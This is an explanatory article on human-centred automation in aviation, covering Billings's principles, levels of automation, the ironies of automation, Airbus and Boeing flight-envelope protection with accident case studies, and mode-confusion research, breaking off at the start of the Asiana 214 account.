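# Human-centred automation in aviation and other safety-critical work: which designs keep operators in control

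## What human-centred automation means

Human-centred automation means designing automatic systems so that the person responsible for the result stays in command, knows what the systems are doing and can step in. That person, the operator, may be a pilot, an air traffic controller, a doctor, a driver or the user of an AI agent. The idea developed in aviation in the 1980s and early 1990s, once computers could do most of the continuous work of flying an airliner. The difficulty is that when automation does a job well, the operator has little to do and is therefore badly placed to notice a fault or take over.

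### How the pilot became a supervisor

Automatic flight control is almost as old as powered flight. Orville Wright demonstrated hands-off flying with an automatic stabiliser in 1913, and by the 1930s long-distance pilots considered an autopilot essential. In *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, the NASA researcher Charles Billings (1991) recounts how later equipment reduced the cockpit crew. The radio operator went when radios improved, the navigator when navigation systems could work out the aircraft's position by themselves, and then the flight engineer, who had looked after the fuel, electrical and hydraulic systems. The two remaining pilots spent less time moving the controls and more time programming and watching the automation.

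Engineers call this arrangement supervisory control. The US National Academies, in a chapter on the subject, describe its workload as light and boring during routine work and extremely demanding when action is critical. Training for it is also difficult, because each emergency is one of a vast number of possible events, most of which will never happen in the system's lifetime.

Wiener and Curry (1980) set out the early worries about cockpit automation in *Flight-Deck Automation*. Microprocessors had become cheap enough to automate almost any cockpit function, so Wiener and Curry asked which functions designers should automate. Rising fuel prices created strong pressure to automate, and one analysis of a major US airline suggested that a 3% saving in fuel could raise its profits by 23%. There was also a safety case, since crashes into terrain had fallen sharply after Congress required ground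 proximity warnings in 1974, although pilots complained about the false alarms.

Wiener and Curry, by contrast, doubted that automation removes human error, and a 1979 accident shows why. The Nord 262, a twin-engined propeller aircraft, had a device that detected a loss of engine power during take-off and turned that engine's propeller blades edge-on to the air to cut their drag. It was meant to stop a hurried crew from shutting down the wrong engine. On a flight out of Los Angeles, a broken hydraulic hose triggered the device on the right engine, which had lost no power. This led the crew to shut down the left engine, the mistake the device was meant to prevent, and the aircraft came down in the Pacific with loss of life.

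The other worry is that people who supervise automation stop watching it, as happened before a crash in the Florida Everglades in December 1972. An Eastern Airlines L-1011 was flying level at 2,000 feet on autopilot while its crew tried to work out why a landing-gear light had not come on. The autopilot stopped holding the altitude. A chime sounded in the cockpit, and a radar controller who could see the descent asked the crew vaguely how things were going. Nobody on board noticed that they were losing height before the aircraft hit the ground.

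The third concern was loss of skill, for which the evidence was weaker. Instructors told Wiener and Curry that good first officers became passive after eight or nine months on the highly automated L-1011. One airline doubled en-route training for first officers who moved from the L-1011 to the older Boeing 707 to train as captains. No accident report had yet cited lost flying skill as a cause, and researchers did not measure the loss until decades later.

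### The principles of 1991

By 1989 the US airlines' trade association was complaining that the industry had no scientifically based philosophy for dividing tasks between pilots and machines. Billings wrote his report largely in response. He defined human-centred automation as automation that works cooperatively with human operators towards stated objectives, and he based its principles on the single premise that the pilot bears ultimate responsibility for the safety of the flight. US regulations already gave the captain almost unlimited authority to meet that responsibility. Authority here means the power to decide what the system does, including the power to overrule it. Billings derived from his premise the axiom that the human operator must be in command, and then derived a chain of corollaries from that axiom.

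To command effectively, the operator must be actively involved, either by flying or by managing the people and machines that do. Involvement requires information about how the flight is going. The operator must also be able to monitor the automation, because automation fails, and digital equipment tends to fail in ways that nobody anticipated. Monitoring works only if the automation is predictable, because a pilot recognises a fault by comparing what the system is doing with a mental model of what it normally does.

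Two further corollaries get less attention. The automation should monitor the operator, since people also fail. Each party must also know what the others intend, because an observer cannot tell whether an action is a mistake without knowing its purpose.

These principles rule out some designs. A fully autonomous machine is by definition not human-centred, because the person has no critical role once it is built. Automation must not put an aircraft into a state that a human crew could not manage if the automation then failed. Billings also objected to certain engine controllers of the day, whose behaviour he called potentially insubordinate. When they detected that an engine was turning too fast, they cut it to idle without checking whether any other engine was running, and the pilots could not disable the feature.

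Billings drew on accident files, incident reports and 35 years of work with pilots and manufacturers, and he conceded that many of his points were arguable. Accident files are a lopsided source because they cover the flights on which automation and crew failed together but very few of those on which automation prevented a crash. He also acknowledged that there was no evidence that flying had become less safe since highly automated aircraft arrived. Part of his case was that people could reason under uncertainty and learn from experience, while the computers of 1991 could do so only in narrow, well-understood domains. That comparison is now dated. His argument from responsibility has aged much less, because it holds for as long as the law and the public expect a particular person to answer for the outcome.

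### Levels of automation

The principles require an involved operator but do not specify how much of the work the machine should do. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) gives designers a way to decide by splitting any task into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each function has its own level of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic, so a system can be highly automated in some functions and much less so in others.

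An autopilot holding altitude performs all four functions, but only within a goal the pilot chooses. It gathers information through sensors on the fuselage that measure outside air pressure. A computer converts the pressure into a height and compares it with the height the pilot set. If the aircraft is 50 feet low, the control program selects a small nose-up correction, and motors move the elevators, the hinged surfaces on the tail that raise or lower the nose. Simpler devices perform only the earlier functions. An altitude alerter sounds a tone when the aircraft strays from its set height, and a flight director displays a steering cue for the pilot, who still flies the aircraft.

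| Function | Altitude alerter | Flight director | Autopilot holding altitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Machine | Machine | Machine |
| Analysing it | Machine | Machine | Machine |
| Choosing the correction | Pilot | Machine suggests, pilot decides | Machine |
| Carrying it out | Pilot | Pilot | Machine |

Under the model, designers choosing among such designs should first consider how each affects the operator's mental workload, situation awareness, complacency and skill. They should then consider the automation's reliability and the consequences of a wrong action.

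The levels describe only the tasks that have been automated, and problems can arise in closely related tasks that have not. Wiener and Curry cite an incident in which an aircraft levelled off automatically at a chosen altitude with its engines at idle. An autopilot that controls only pitch can hold altitude without power for a while by raising the nose, but the aircraft loses speed. This aircraft had slowed almost to a stall before anyone noticed. The report was brief, but Wiener and Curry wondered whether the crew had expected an automatic throttle to add power.

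They had also distinguished automating control from automating monitoring, a distinction the four functions do not capture. A designer can automate either one and leave the other to a person. A ground proximity warning system, for example, automates monitoring even when the pilot is flying entirely by hand.

### Approving, objecting and failing to notice

In 1980 Wiener and Curry asked whether an automatic system should change something and then inform the operator, or wait until the operator had acknowledged the change. The second approach is now called management by consent, in which the machine acts only after the operator approves. The first is called management by exception, in which the machine acts unless the operator objects. They are adjacent steps on the ten-step scale of automation that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published in 1978. At step five the computer carries out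 its suggestion if the person approves, and at step six it gives the person a limited time to veto it.

Airliners use both. The Airbus A320 will not begin a programmed descent from cruising altitude until the pilot enables it, which Billings believed was the first case of management by consent in aircraft automation. Otherwise, a modern flight management system, the computer that stores and follows the route, flies the whole programmed journey unless the pilots change it.

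Requiring consent takes time and attention, but it brings the operator back to the task at each important step. Billings leaned towards it, particularly for the decision-making systems he expected to see in cockpits later. He said the consent has to be informed, but admitted that nobody yet knew how to stop it from becoming perfunctory. A pilot who has approved a hundred sensible descents may approve the next without reading it, and the design then works like management by exception, except that the pilot has to press a button. Adding made-up tasks does not solve this, because pilots resent and evade work whose only purpose is to prove that they are awake.

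Three terms describe what goes wrong when supervision weakens. Complacency means monitoring the automation less closely because it has worked well so far. Loss of situation awareness means the operator no longer accurately understands what the system is doing and what it will do next. Automation bias means following a wrong machine recommendation, or missing a problem because the machine did not flag it.

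Two take-off accidents, involving a Northwest MD-82 at Detroit and a Delta Boeing 727 at Dallas, fit the last part of that definition. According to Billings, both crews apparently skipped the check that the aircraft was properly set up for take-off, and the warning systems that should have alerted them did not work. The warning was meant as a backup, but after years of dependable service, crews had come to treat such devices as their first line of defence.

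It is harder to judge a crew that follows a false warning. In 1976, the stall warning on a Texas International DC-9 went off as the nose lifted during take-off at Denver, although speed and attitude were normal. The crew rejected the take-off and ran off the end of the runway. Wiener and Curry thought the pilots had little choice. They had a split second to decide, and continuing could have been far worse if the warning had been true. Relying on a machine can be reasonable even when it turns out to be wrong, so a bad outcome alone is poor evidence of automation bias.

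### The ironies of automation

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, turned these scattered worries into an argument in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She wrote mainly about chemical plants and similar process industries, with some examples from the cockpit.

1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate. The operator keeps whatever is left over, together with the duty to watch the machine and to take over when it cannot cope.
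2. Physical skill decays without use, especially the timing and size of corrections. A practised operator moves a process smoothly to a new setting. One who is out of practice overshoots, and then cannot easily tell whether the swings come from the fault or from the corrections.
3. Knowledge decays as well. People recall best what they use often, and they come to understand a plant by acting on it and seeing the result.
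4. A picture of the current state takes time to build. Operators of manually controlled plants would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing.
5. Even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour.
6. When the operator does have to take over, something has usually gone wrong already. The moment calls for unusual actions, and so for more skill than average and a lighter load than average.

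Bainbridge concluded that automation leaves the operator with a job that only someone already controlling the process could do. It removes the routine work that kept the operator in practice, but the operator must still handle the cases that need practice most. The most successful systems, which hardly ever need a person to step in, may therefore need the greatest investment in training.

She also argued that when a computer makes decisions because it can weigh more factors, faster, than a person can, the operator cannot verify those decisions as they happen. The operator can judge only whether they look acceptable, yet the computer was installed because human judgement was not good enough for this task. If the operator must check the details, the computer has to decide by methods and at a speed that the operator can follow, even where other methods would be technically better.

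The argument does not apply everywhere. Where a plant can shut down cheaply and safely, Bainbridge recommended letting it do so automatically, so that nobody has to take over. Some nuclear reactor faults develop within seconds, too fast for any person to respond, and she thought a reactor should not be built without a reliable automatic response to them. An aircraft in the air is the difficult case because it cannot be shut down safely. Training can help maintain skill and knowledge, and she suggested a short period of hands-on control in every shift, or simulator practice where that was impossible. But simulator practice cannot tell pilots what their aircraft has been doing for the past ten minutes. They can know that only by being involved in the flight, a point Billings later put near the top of his list.

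The evidence in "Ironies of Automation" is uneven. Its account of the limits of attention rests on laboratory experiments, and its contrast between practised and unpractised operators rests on several plant studies. It gives no figure for how fast skill fades under automation, which Wiener and Curry had listed as an open question three years earlier. It also reports some evidence in favour of automation. In one set of simulator experiments, people did better by hand when they had only one thing to control, but the autopilot gave better results in a complex cockpit. The ironies are therefore a good reason to choose carefully what to automate and to deal with the consequences, but a poor reason to go back to flying everything by hand.

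The ironies of automation have not disappeared with time. Bainbridge noted a fear that the automated plants of 1983 relied on the skills of people who had once run them manually, and that their successors would never acquire those skills. Almost thirty years later, *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?* (Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues, 2012) examined case studies from three fields that depend on complex technology to identify where the ironies persisted.

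### Dividing the work, or working as a team

Before designers spoke of levels of automation, they used a simpler method called the Fitts list, after the psychologist Paul Fitts. They listed what people do better and what machines do better, and assigned tasks accordingly. Bainbridge considered this insufficient because it ignores how people and machines will work together and what will keep the operator skilled and motivated.

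Critics make a similar complaint about levels of automation. They object that rating how much of each function the machine performs treats the work as a fixed quantity to be divided. In the altitude hold example, the crew no longer has to work the elevators, but it has new tasks: selecting the altitude, confirming that the autopilot has accepted it, monitoring the speed, and noticing if the autopilot disconnects. Parasuraman and colleagues accept part of this criticism, acknowledging that automation changes human activity and does not merely replace it. But two autopilots can have the same level on all four functions even if only one gives a clear warning when it disconnects, and that warning could matter more than the level to a crew busy with a faulty light.

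The alternative is to treat person and machine as a team and to design the coordination between them. David Woods, who studies how people work with complex machines, and the aerospace engineer Amy Pritchett are two of its best-known advocates. Designers who take this approach ask whether each party can see what the other is doing, anticipate what it will do next and redirect it, and whether the person responsible for a task also has authority over it. Research that Bainbridge reviewed supports this approach. Operators need to know which tasks the computer is handling and how, or they have the same problems as a human crew in which nobody is sure who is doing what.

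*How To Make the Most of Your Human* (Schutte, 2015) describes a procedure for applying human-centred automation to the flight deck. The designer first decides why the aircraft needs a pilot, then gives the pilot the functions that role requires, and only then adds automation to address specific human weaknesses in performing the role. Schutte argues that assigning each function to whichever of the human or the machine does it best makes poor use of pilots and can even handicap them. This is a design argument supported by examples, and it would be much stronger with a trial in which crews flew better with such a cockpit.

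Levels of automation remain in use partly because they are easy to write down. A regulator can require a system to wait for approval before it acts, but "be a good team member" is hard to certify. Experiments are needed to show whether the level of automation predicts how well people cope, and many have used simplified laboratory tasks whose results may not carry over to a real cockpit or control room. Billings would also have insisted on a limit to the comparison with a team. Human colleagues can share the blame for an accident and an autopilot cannot, so the pilot has to be in charge however well the two coordinate.

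## Flight-envelope protection: whether the pilot or the computer has the last word

Flight-envelope protection is software that keeps an aircraft within its safe flight limits, even when the pilot's inputs would take it beyond them. It is the clearest exception in an airliner to Billings's principle that the operator must be in command, because it works by overruling the pilot. Airbus airliners since the A320 of 1988 have hard limits, which the pilot cannot exceed while the system is working normally. Boeing's 777 and 787 have soft limits, which the pilot can exceed by applying enough force to overcome the resistance in the controls.

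### Fly-by-wire and the edges of the envelope

On older airliners, cables and hydraulic lines link the pilot's controls to the surfaces that steer the aircraft. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the controls send electrical signals to computers, which work out how far each surface should move. An Airbus pilot flies with a sidestick, a short lever beside the seat. Pulling it back commands a load factor rather than a particular elevator angle. Load factor is the wing's lift divided by the aircraft's weight, measured in g (1 g in level flight). Because a computer moves the elevators, designers can program it to follow the pilot's commands only up to a chosen limit.

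The flight envelope is the range of speeds, attitudes and loads within which the aircraft stays controllable and intact. One limit is the stall, which depends on the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. Lift increases with this angle up to a critical point, then falls. Another limit is structural strength. Certification rules require an airliner to withstand at least 2.5 g in service, and its structure must not fail below 1.5 times that load.

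Speed determines whether a pilot who pulls too hard reaches the stall or the structural limit first. At a given angle of attack, lift grows with the square of speed, so the greatest load factor the wing can produce is (speed ÷ stall speed)². An airliner on approach flies at roughly 1.3 times its stall speed, so it can reach only about 1.7 g before it stalls. It would need about 1.6 times its stall speed to reach 2.5 g. The danger in pulling too hard is therefore a stall near the ground and structural failure in a fast dive.

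### Airbus's control laws

Airbus calls the rules that turn stick movements into surface movements control laws. Normal law applies when everything is working, and on the A320 it sets these limits:

1. **Load factor.** With the flaps retracted, the pilot can command anything between 2.5 g and −1 g. With the flaps out the range narrows to between 2 g and 0 g.
2. **Bank.** Up to 33° the aircraft holds whatever bank the pilot leaves it in. Beyond that the pilot has to keep the stick over, and the aircraft rolls back to 33° on release. Full deflection gives 67° at most. A level turn needs a load factor of 1 ÷ cos(bank), which at 67° comes to just over 2.5 g, so the two limits agree.
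3. **Pitch.** The nose can rise to 30° above the horizon, or somewhat less at low speed, and drop to 15° below it.
4. **Angle of attack.** Above a threshold that Airbus calls AlphaProt, the stick stops commanding load factor and commands angle of attack directly. If the pilot lets go, the aircraft settles at AlphaProt. Holding the stick fully back takes it towards a higher value, AlphaMax, which is still short of the stall.

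These limits hold only while the computers have enough power and good data. After certain failures the system drops to alternate law, which keeps some of the protections, and after further failures to direct law, in which the control surfaces follow the stick with no protections. This keeps a computer without trustworthy data from overruling the pilot, but it also removes protections when something has already gone wrong. Air France 447 was in alternate law when it stalled over the Atlantic in 2009.

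Airbus also provided for an aircraft that is far outside the envelope. According to an extract from the crew manual on the pilots' forum PPRuNe, a bank of more than 125° or a nose more than 50° up triggers a separate control law that keeps only the load-factor limit, which leaves the pilot freer to recover.

### Boeing's resisting controls

The 777, which entered service in 1995, is also fly-by-wire, but it kept the traditional column and wheel. If the pilot banks beyond 35°, the wheel pushes back, and if the pilot lets go, the aircraft rolls back to 30°. A pilot who holds the wheel against that force can keep rolling. As the aircraft slows towards a stall, the column becomes heavier to pull and a motor shakes it, but a pilot who keeps pulling can stall the aircraft. The system sets no fixed limit on load factor. The 787 follows the same approach.

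Boeing also gave these crews a guarded switch on the overhead panel that disconnects the primary flight computers and puts the controls into a direct mode without protections. Airbus has no single equivalent switch, and its absence mattered on a Lufthansa flight in 2014.

### The case for each

The case for a hard limit is strongest when a crew flying in cloud hears a warning of a hill ahead and needs the steepest climb the wing can give. Without stall protection, the frightened pilot has to pull until the stall warnings start, then hold the aircraft just short of a stall by feel. The aircraft may hit the hill if the pilot pulls too little, or stall into it if the pilot pulls too much. In an Airbus in normal law, the pilot holds the stick fully back and the computers keep the aircraft just short of a stall.

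The objection to hard limits is that the designer decides in advance what the pilot may do in an emergency the designer never saw. Marianne Rudisill of NASA writes in *Crew/Automation Interaction in Space Transportation Systems* that envelope protection stops crews from flying manoeuvres outside the operating envelope "even during an emergency". She also describes an accident that supporters of soft limits can cite. In 1985 a China Airlines Boeing 747 lost power on one engine, and the autopilot compensated until it ran out of control authority and the aircraft fell into a dive. The pilot recovered after the aircraft had fallen some 30,000 feet, in a pull-out that tore pieces off the tail and reached about 5 g, twice the load the 747 was designed to meet in service. The aircraft landed safely.

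Pulling harder brings an aircraft out of a dive in less height. At a given speed, the height needed is roughly proportional to 1 ÷ (load factor − 1), so a 5 g pull-out takes about three-eighths of the height of one at 2.5 g. That difference could have saved the people on board if the dive had started lower. But this 747 levelled out with more than 9,000 feet to spare, so it is not clear that the crew needed 5 g. A hard limit on bank might also have prevented the roll that led to the dive.

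The two sides are partly arguing about different limits. A wing gives less lift beyond the stalling angle, so a hard limit set exactly there takes almost nothing useful from the pilot. A hard limit on load factor, however, stops the pilot from using the structure's reserve strength. Hard limits are therefore easiest to justify for angle of attack, and soft limits for load factor. How close to the stall the designer sets the limit also matters, as the landing on the Hudson River showed.

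### US Airways 1549: full back stick above the river

In January 2009 an A320 climbing out of New York's LaGuardia airport hit a flock of Canada geese at about 2,800 feet and lost almost all thrust from both engines. The captain ditched in the Hudson, and everyone on board survived. The US accident investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), published its final report in 2010.

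The aircraft kept its protections partly because the captain started the auxiliary power unit, a small turbine that drives a generator, soon after the strike. The crew never reached that item on the checklist, which Airbus had written for failures above 20,000 feet. The NTSB found that the aircraft would have dropped out of normal law without the extra power.

The captain believed he was holding the recommended gliding speed, but the flight recorder showed the aircraft flying slower. In the last 200 feet it was 15 to 19 knots below the lowest speed a pilot would normally select. A spoken low-speed warning should have alerted him, but it probably stayed silent because ground-proximity alerts, 15 of them in the last 300 feet, took priority. The aircraft was in angle-of-attack protection from 150 feet down to the water.

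In the last 50 feet the captain pulled the stick all the way back to flare (raise the nose to soften the touchdown), but the nose did not rise as far as it could have. The A320 hit the water at an angle of attack between 13° and 14°, below the maximum of 17.5° for its weight and flap setting. The protection can damp a pilot's nose-up inputs before the aircraft reaches AlphaMax, and it did so here. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, wrote in a short account that the protection "inhibited the flare".

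The NTSB was more careful. It found that the protection had limited the captain's nose-up inputs with about 3.5° of angle of attack still available, but had also let him pull fully back without risking a stall. It attributed the difficult flare, high descent rate and fuselage damage to the low airspeed. It did not calculate how much the extra 3.5° would have softened the touchdown. Pilots who later tried the ditching in a simulator met all of Airbus's touchdown targets in only one of 12 attempts, even though they knew what was coming.

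On balance the accident supports the hard limit. A captain who was too busy to watch his airspeed could pull as hard as he liked without stalling. A soft limit would have let him use the last few degrees of angle of attack, but it would also have let him stall 50 feet above the river. But Airbus's training did not tell pilots that the protection could damp their inputs in this way, and the NTSB recommended that the FAA require airlines flying Airbus aircraft to teach it.

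### When the sensors are wrong

Unlike US Airways 1549, Qantas flight 72 had some faulty angle-of-attack readings. The A330 was cruising off Western Australia in October 2008 when one of its three units supplying air data, such as speed and angle of attack, began sending brief false values called spikes. The unit's processor had probably attached the label of one measurement to the value of another.

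The flight-control computers had a defence against false angle-of-attack readings. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset* (2011), they compared all three readings and normally used the average of the first two. If either of those two strayed from the others, the computers used a remembered value for 1.2 seconds. The defence failed when a second spike arrived 1.2 seconds after the first, just as the computers stopped using the remembered value. They then treated a false high angle as real and pushed the nose down.

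The command lasted less than two seconds, but it threw almost everyone not wearing a seat belt up to the ceiling. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, 12 of them seriously. Airbus told the investigators, in a passage reproduced in another PPRuNe discussion, that angle-of-attack protection supplied 4° of the 10° elevator movement and that a related function for countering unwanted nose-up movements supplied the rest.

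The captain pulled back at once, but the aircraft did not respond for about two seconds. A second, milder pitch-down followed less than three minutes later. The ATSB's full report describes fault messages scrolling faster than the crew could deal with them, and false stall and overspeed warnings that they could not silence. After the second upset the system dropped to alternate law, but the crew thought it was in direct law.

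Better logic would have helped in the first two seconds, but no switch would have. Airbus rewrote the logic so that false data from any one unit can no longer cause such a pitch-down. The ATSB knew of no other similar event in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and A340. It also noted that peer reviews, a safety assessment, simulations and tests during development had all missed the flaw. False angle-of-attack data also set off MCAS, the system involved in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

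Comparing three sensors fails when the two that agree are wrong. This happened on 5 November 2014, when Lufthansa flight 1829, an A321 with 109 people on board, was climbing out of Bilbao. Two of its three angle-of-attack sensors froze at about 4.5°, so when the computers compared the readings, the working sensor was the one that differed.

At first the frozen value did no harm because it was below AlphaProt, the threshold for protection. But AlphaProt falls as an aircraft flies closer to the speed of sound. The German investigators' *Interim Report* (BFU, 2015) states that it had fallen to 4.2° by the time the co-pilot noticed something odd on the speed scale and disconnected the autopilot. The computers were using an angle 0.3° higher, so the protection came on at once and lowered the nose. The co-pilot pulled the stick three-quarters of the way back, but the aircraft still descended, reaching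 4,000 feet a minute. The captain took over, pulled the stick fully back and levelled off at about 27,000 feet, after losing some 4,000 feet.

He then had to keep the stick more than halfway back to stay level. The crew found no procedure in their handbook that fitted, so they exchanged messages with Lufthansa's technicians on the ground. They first switched off the air data unit attached to the sensor that was working, which changed nothing. The technicians then worked out that the other two sensors had probably frozen. When the crew switched off one of those units, about 55 minutes after the upset began, the system went into alternate law, the protection disappeared and the aircraft flew normally on autopilot again.

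A month later Airbus gave crews a procedure for switching off two of the three air data units. It warned that in such a case even full back stick might not stop the nose from dropping. The European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) made the procedure mandatory the next day. Switching off the units deprives the computers of the data they need for normal law. This is an indirect way to switch off a protection, but a crew that knows the procedure no longer needs an hour and a team of engineers to do it. The aircraft can then stall, so the crew has to be sure that the protection is wrong.

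Flight-envelope protection acted when it should not have at Bilbao, but it can also fail to act when a crew is counting on it, because frozen sensors can hide a real stall. This happened off Perpignan in November 2008, when an A320 crashed during low-speed checks, killing all seven people on board. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that ice had blocked the aircraft's angle-of-attack sensors and that the crew did not know. According to the investigators' statement of cause, quoted in a PPRuNe thread on the crash, the crew lost control during an improvised demonstration of the protections, which could not be triggered because the sensors were blocked.

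### The recall of late 2025

On 30 October 2025 a JetBlue A320 pitched down by itself while cruising from Cancun to Newark. The autopilot stayed on and corrected the movement. The aircraft lost about 100 feet and 22 people had minor injuries, according to the NTSB's preliminary report as cited in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset*.

A month later Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt data critical to the flight controls, and asked airlines to install protective software or hardware at once. Reuters reported in *Airbus issues major A320 recall after flight-control incident* (2025) that this would affect some 6,000 jets, more than half the A320-family fleet. The fault concerned the elevator aileron computer (ELAC), which helps move the surfaces that pitch and roll the aircraft. The law firm Clyde & Co wrote in *Airbus safety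 issues demonstrate airlines resilience to minimise disruption* (2025) that, in the worst case, the elevators could move in a way that overstressed the airframe.

The cause of the JetBlue event is in dispute. The French investigation agency, the BEA, says in its preliminary notice, *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB*, that the pitch-down lasted four or five seconds and probably happened while control was switching from one ELAC to another. According to AirlineGeeks's *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent*, passengers suing the two companies cite the notice because it does not mention solar radiation. The radiation and switchover explanations may be compatible, since corrupted data in one computer could plausibly cause a switchover.

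Nothing published about the event suggests that angle-of-attack protection triggered, so it is weaker evidence about hard limits than Qantas 72 or Lufthansa 1829. The event is relevant to fly-by-wire systems in general, including Boeing's. Still, the load-factor limit exists to prevent overstress, and here a faulty computer in the same control system might have caused it. A hard limit is only as reliable as the sensors that feed it and the computers that enforce it. An off switch would be little use against a fault that lasts only five seconds, so the fleet had to be repaired.

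### What accident statistics can and cannot show

Decades of accident records cannot show with any confidence whether one approach is much safer than the other. The usual comparison, the A320 against the Boeing 737, does not address the question because the 737 is not a fly-by-wire aircraft with soft limits like the 777's. The fair comparison is of the 777 and 787 with Airbus's long-haul types, but these differ in age, airlines, routes and training as well as in their limits. Airbus's own accident statistics group its fly-by-wire aircraft in the same generation as the 777 and 787, so a low rate of loss-of-control accidents in that generation does not show which kind of limit is responsible.

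Crashes are also too rare to show reliably which design is safer. Suppose one design averaged one loss-of-control crash every 20 million flights and the other one every 40 million. After 40 million flights each, we would expect two crashes with the first design and one with the second, but about 39% of the time the worse design would, by chance, have no more crashes than the better one.

Accident records also leave out most of the successes, as Billings's files did. In July 2012 the speed of an Air France A321 fell unnoticed on approach to Paris until the angle-of-attack protection triggered. The aircraft was undamaged, and the event is known because the French investigation agency, the BEA, described it in *Undetected Decrease in Approach Speed, Triggering of High Angle of Attack Protection* (2014). A 777 pilot who avoids a collision by using extra force on the control wheel to override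 the protection may also leave no accident record. Simulator trials could compare the designs more directly by giving crews the same terrain warning or frozen sensors under each kind of limit and measuring how much height they lose.

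## Mode confusion: crews surprised by what the autopilot does

Pilots can lose control of the automation even when nothing overrules them, because they may misunderstand what they have told it to do. A mode is a setting that determines how the automation behaves and what a given input does. Mode confusion occurs when the operator is wrong about which mode the automation is in. The usual result is an automation surprise, in which the automation does something the operator did not expect or fails to do something they did expect.

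The simplest case is a control that does different things in different modes. In January 1992 an Air Inter A320 descending towards Strasbourg flew into a mountain, and 87 of the 96 people on board died. One knob on its autopilot panel set either an angle of descent or a rate of descent, depending on the mode. French investigators could not establish for certain what the crew had done. One likely explanation was that the pilots dialled in an angle of 3.3° while the panel was in the other mode, where the same two digits meant 3,300 feet a minute. That is about four times as steep as they would have intended. Airbus later changed the panel to show descent rates with four digits, so that the two settings no longer looked alike.

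### How a mode changes without a command

An airliner's autopilot works alongside an autothrottle, which moves the thrust levers. The flight management system can give both of them targets from the stored route. Pilots can also set individual targets, such as a heading or an altitude, on a panel below the windscreen. The mode annunciator, a row of short codes on the main flight display, shows which modes are active and which are armed, meaning ready to start when some condition is met.

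The mode determines whether the autopilot or the autothrottle controls speed. In some modes the autopilot holds the flight path while the autothrottle adjusts thrust to hold the speed. In others the thrust stays fixed, at climb power or at idle, and the autopilot holds the speed by raising or lowering the nose. A pilot who has lost track of the mode may therefore not know which system is controlling the speed, or whether either one is.

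Some modes start without a command. As an aircraft climbs towards its selected altitude, the autopilot changes to a capture mode that levels it off. The height at which this happens varies with speed and rate of climb, and the crew cannot set it. Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe, in *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, gave airline pilots a case in which, just as capture begins, a controller changes the cleared altitude to one the aircraft has already passed. The pilot dials in the new altitude, but the aircraft keeps climbing without levelling off, because the autopilot does not respond to the new setting once it is in capture mode. Of the 89 pilots who received this case, 44 gave only acceptable explanations and 37 gave none.

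The autopilot also changes modes to protect the aircraft. If a Boeing 737-300 pilot selects too high a climb rate, the autopilot stops following it and switches to a mode that keeps a safe airspeed. In an experiment by Nadine Sarter and David Woods, 11 of 20 pilots did not know this.

### The experiments of Sarter and Woods

That experiment is the best-known evidence on mode confusion. Each of the 20 airline pilots flew an hour-long simulated trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco (Sarter and Woods, 1993, *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*). Fourteen had flown the 737-300 in service, and the other six were finishing their training on it. Sarter and Woods built the flight around problems they had observed in training or pilots had reported in a survey. At quiet moments, they also asked the pilots what the automation would do next.

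Fewer than six of the 20 had difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route or setting up a holding pattern. Unusual situations were much harder:

- Asked how they would abandon a take-off at 40 knots, 16 pilots left out disconnecting the autothrottle. Below 64 knots it is still driving the thrust levers towards take-off power, so levers that the pilot pulls back will move forward again.
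- Seven knew no way to leave the approach mode once it had locked on to the radio beams that guide the aircraft to the runway. A pilot might have to do this at once to avoid another aircraft.
- Eight switched on the approach mode without first selecting a lower altitude, and were surprised when the aircraft did not descend.
- When the vertical guidance beam failed, some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking at the right display. The only sign was that some indications had disappeared.

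These rates do not measure how often crews get into trouble in service, because Sarter and Woods chose situations they expected to be difficult. The pilots also only described the abandoned take-off, and a pilot with a hand on the levers might have felt them move. But the instructor had told the pilots not to hurry, so time pressure does not explain the errors. Some had been unaware of the gaps in their knowledge, and one said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this."

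Sarter and Woods next studied the A320, whose automation does more without instructions and is more closely interconnected. They asked its pilots to describe automation surprises and how they monitored the aircraft, then ran a simulation of a complete flight. *Team play with a powerful and independent agent* (Sarter and Woods, 2000) reports that mode errors and automation surprises still occurred in the simulation. Pilots also seemed to have more opportunities to intervene too late, or not at all, when the automation did something undesirable. The A320 and 737 experiments used different tasks, so they do not show which aircraft was more confusing overall.

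Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, describe cockpit automation as "strong but sometimes silent". They argue that surprises are most likely when the automation acts without an immediate instruction, the pilot has an incomplete understanding of how it works, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing. Crews usually discovered that something was wrong from the aircraft's behaviour rather than the displays, for example when the aircraft flew through the altitude at which it should have levelled off. Weak feedback also keeps pilots from correcting a wrong idea of how the automation works, because they don't see why a mode changed.

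Work by Mauro and colleagues suggests that experience does not solve the problem. They analysed questionnaires from 178 pilots. The captains among them averaged more than 9,000 hours in automated aircraft. About 83% of the pilots gave only acceptable explanations for why an autopilot overshot a turn on to the runway's centreline, an error that can also happen to a pilot flying by hand. Only 21% did so for why the flight management system failed to meet a height restriction during a programmed descent. Neither flying hours nor experience with automation predicted who did well.

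### Asiana 214: the autothrottle in HOLD

On 6 July 2013 a Boeing 777 struck a sea wall just short of the runway at San Francisco in clear weather. Three of the 291 passengers died. A captain training on the 777 was flying, supervised by an experienced 777 captain on his first flight as an instructor, and a relief first officer was observing. Outside the simulator, the trainee had never flown a visual approach in the 777 without a radio beam for vertical guidance. He told investigators he had felt stressed about it.

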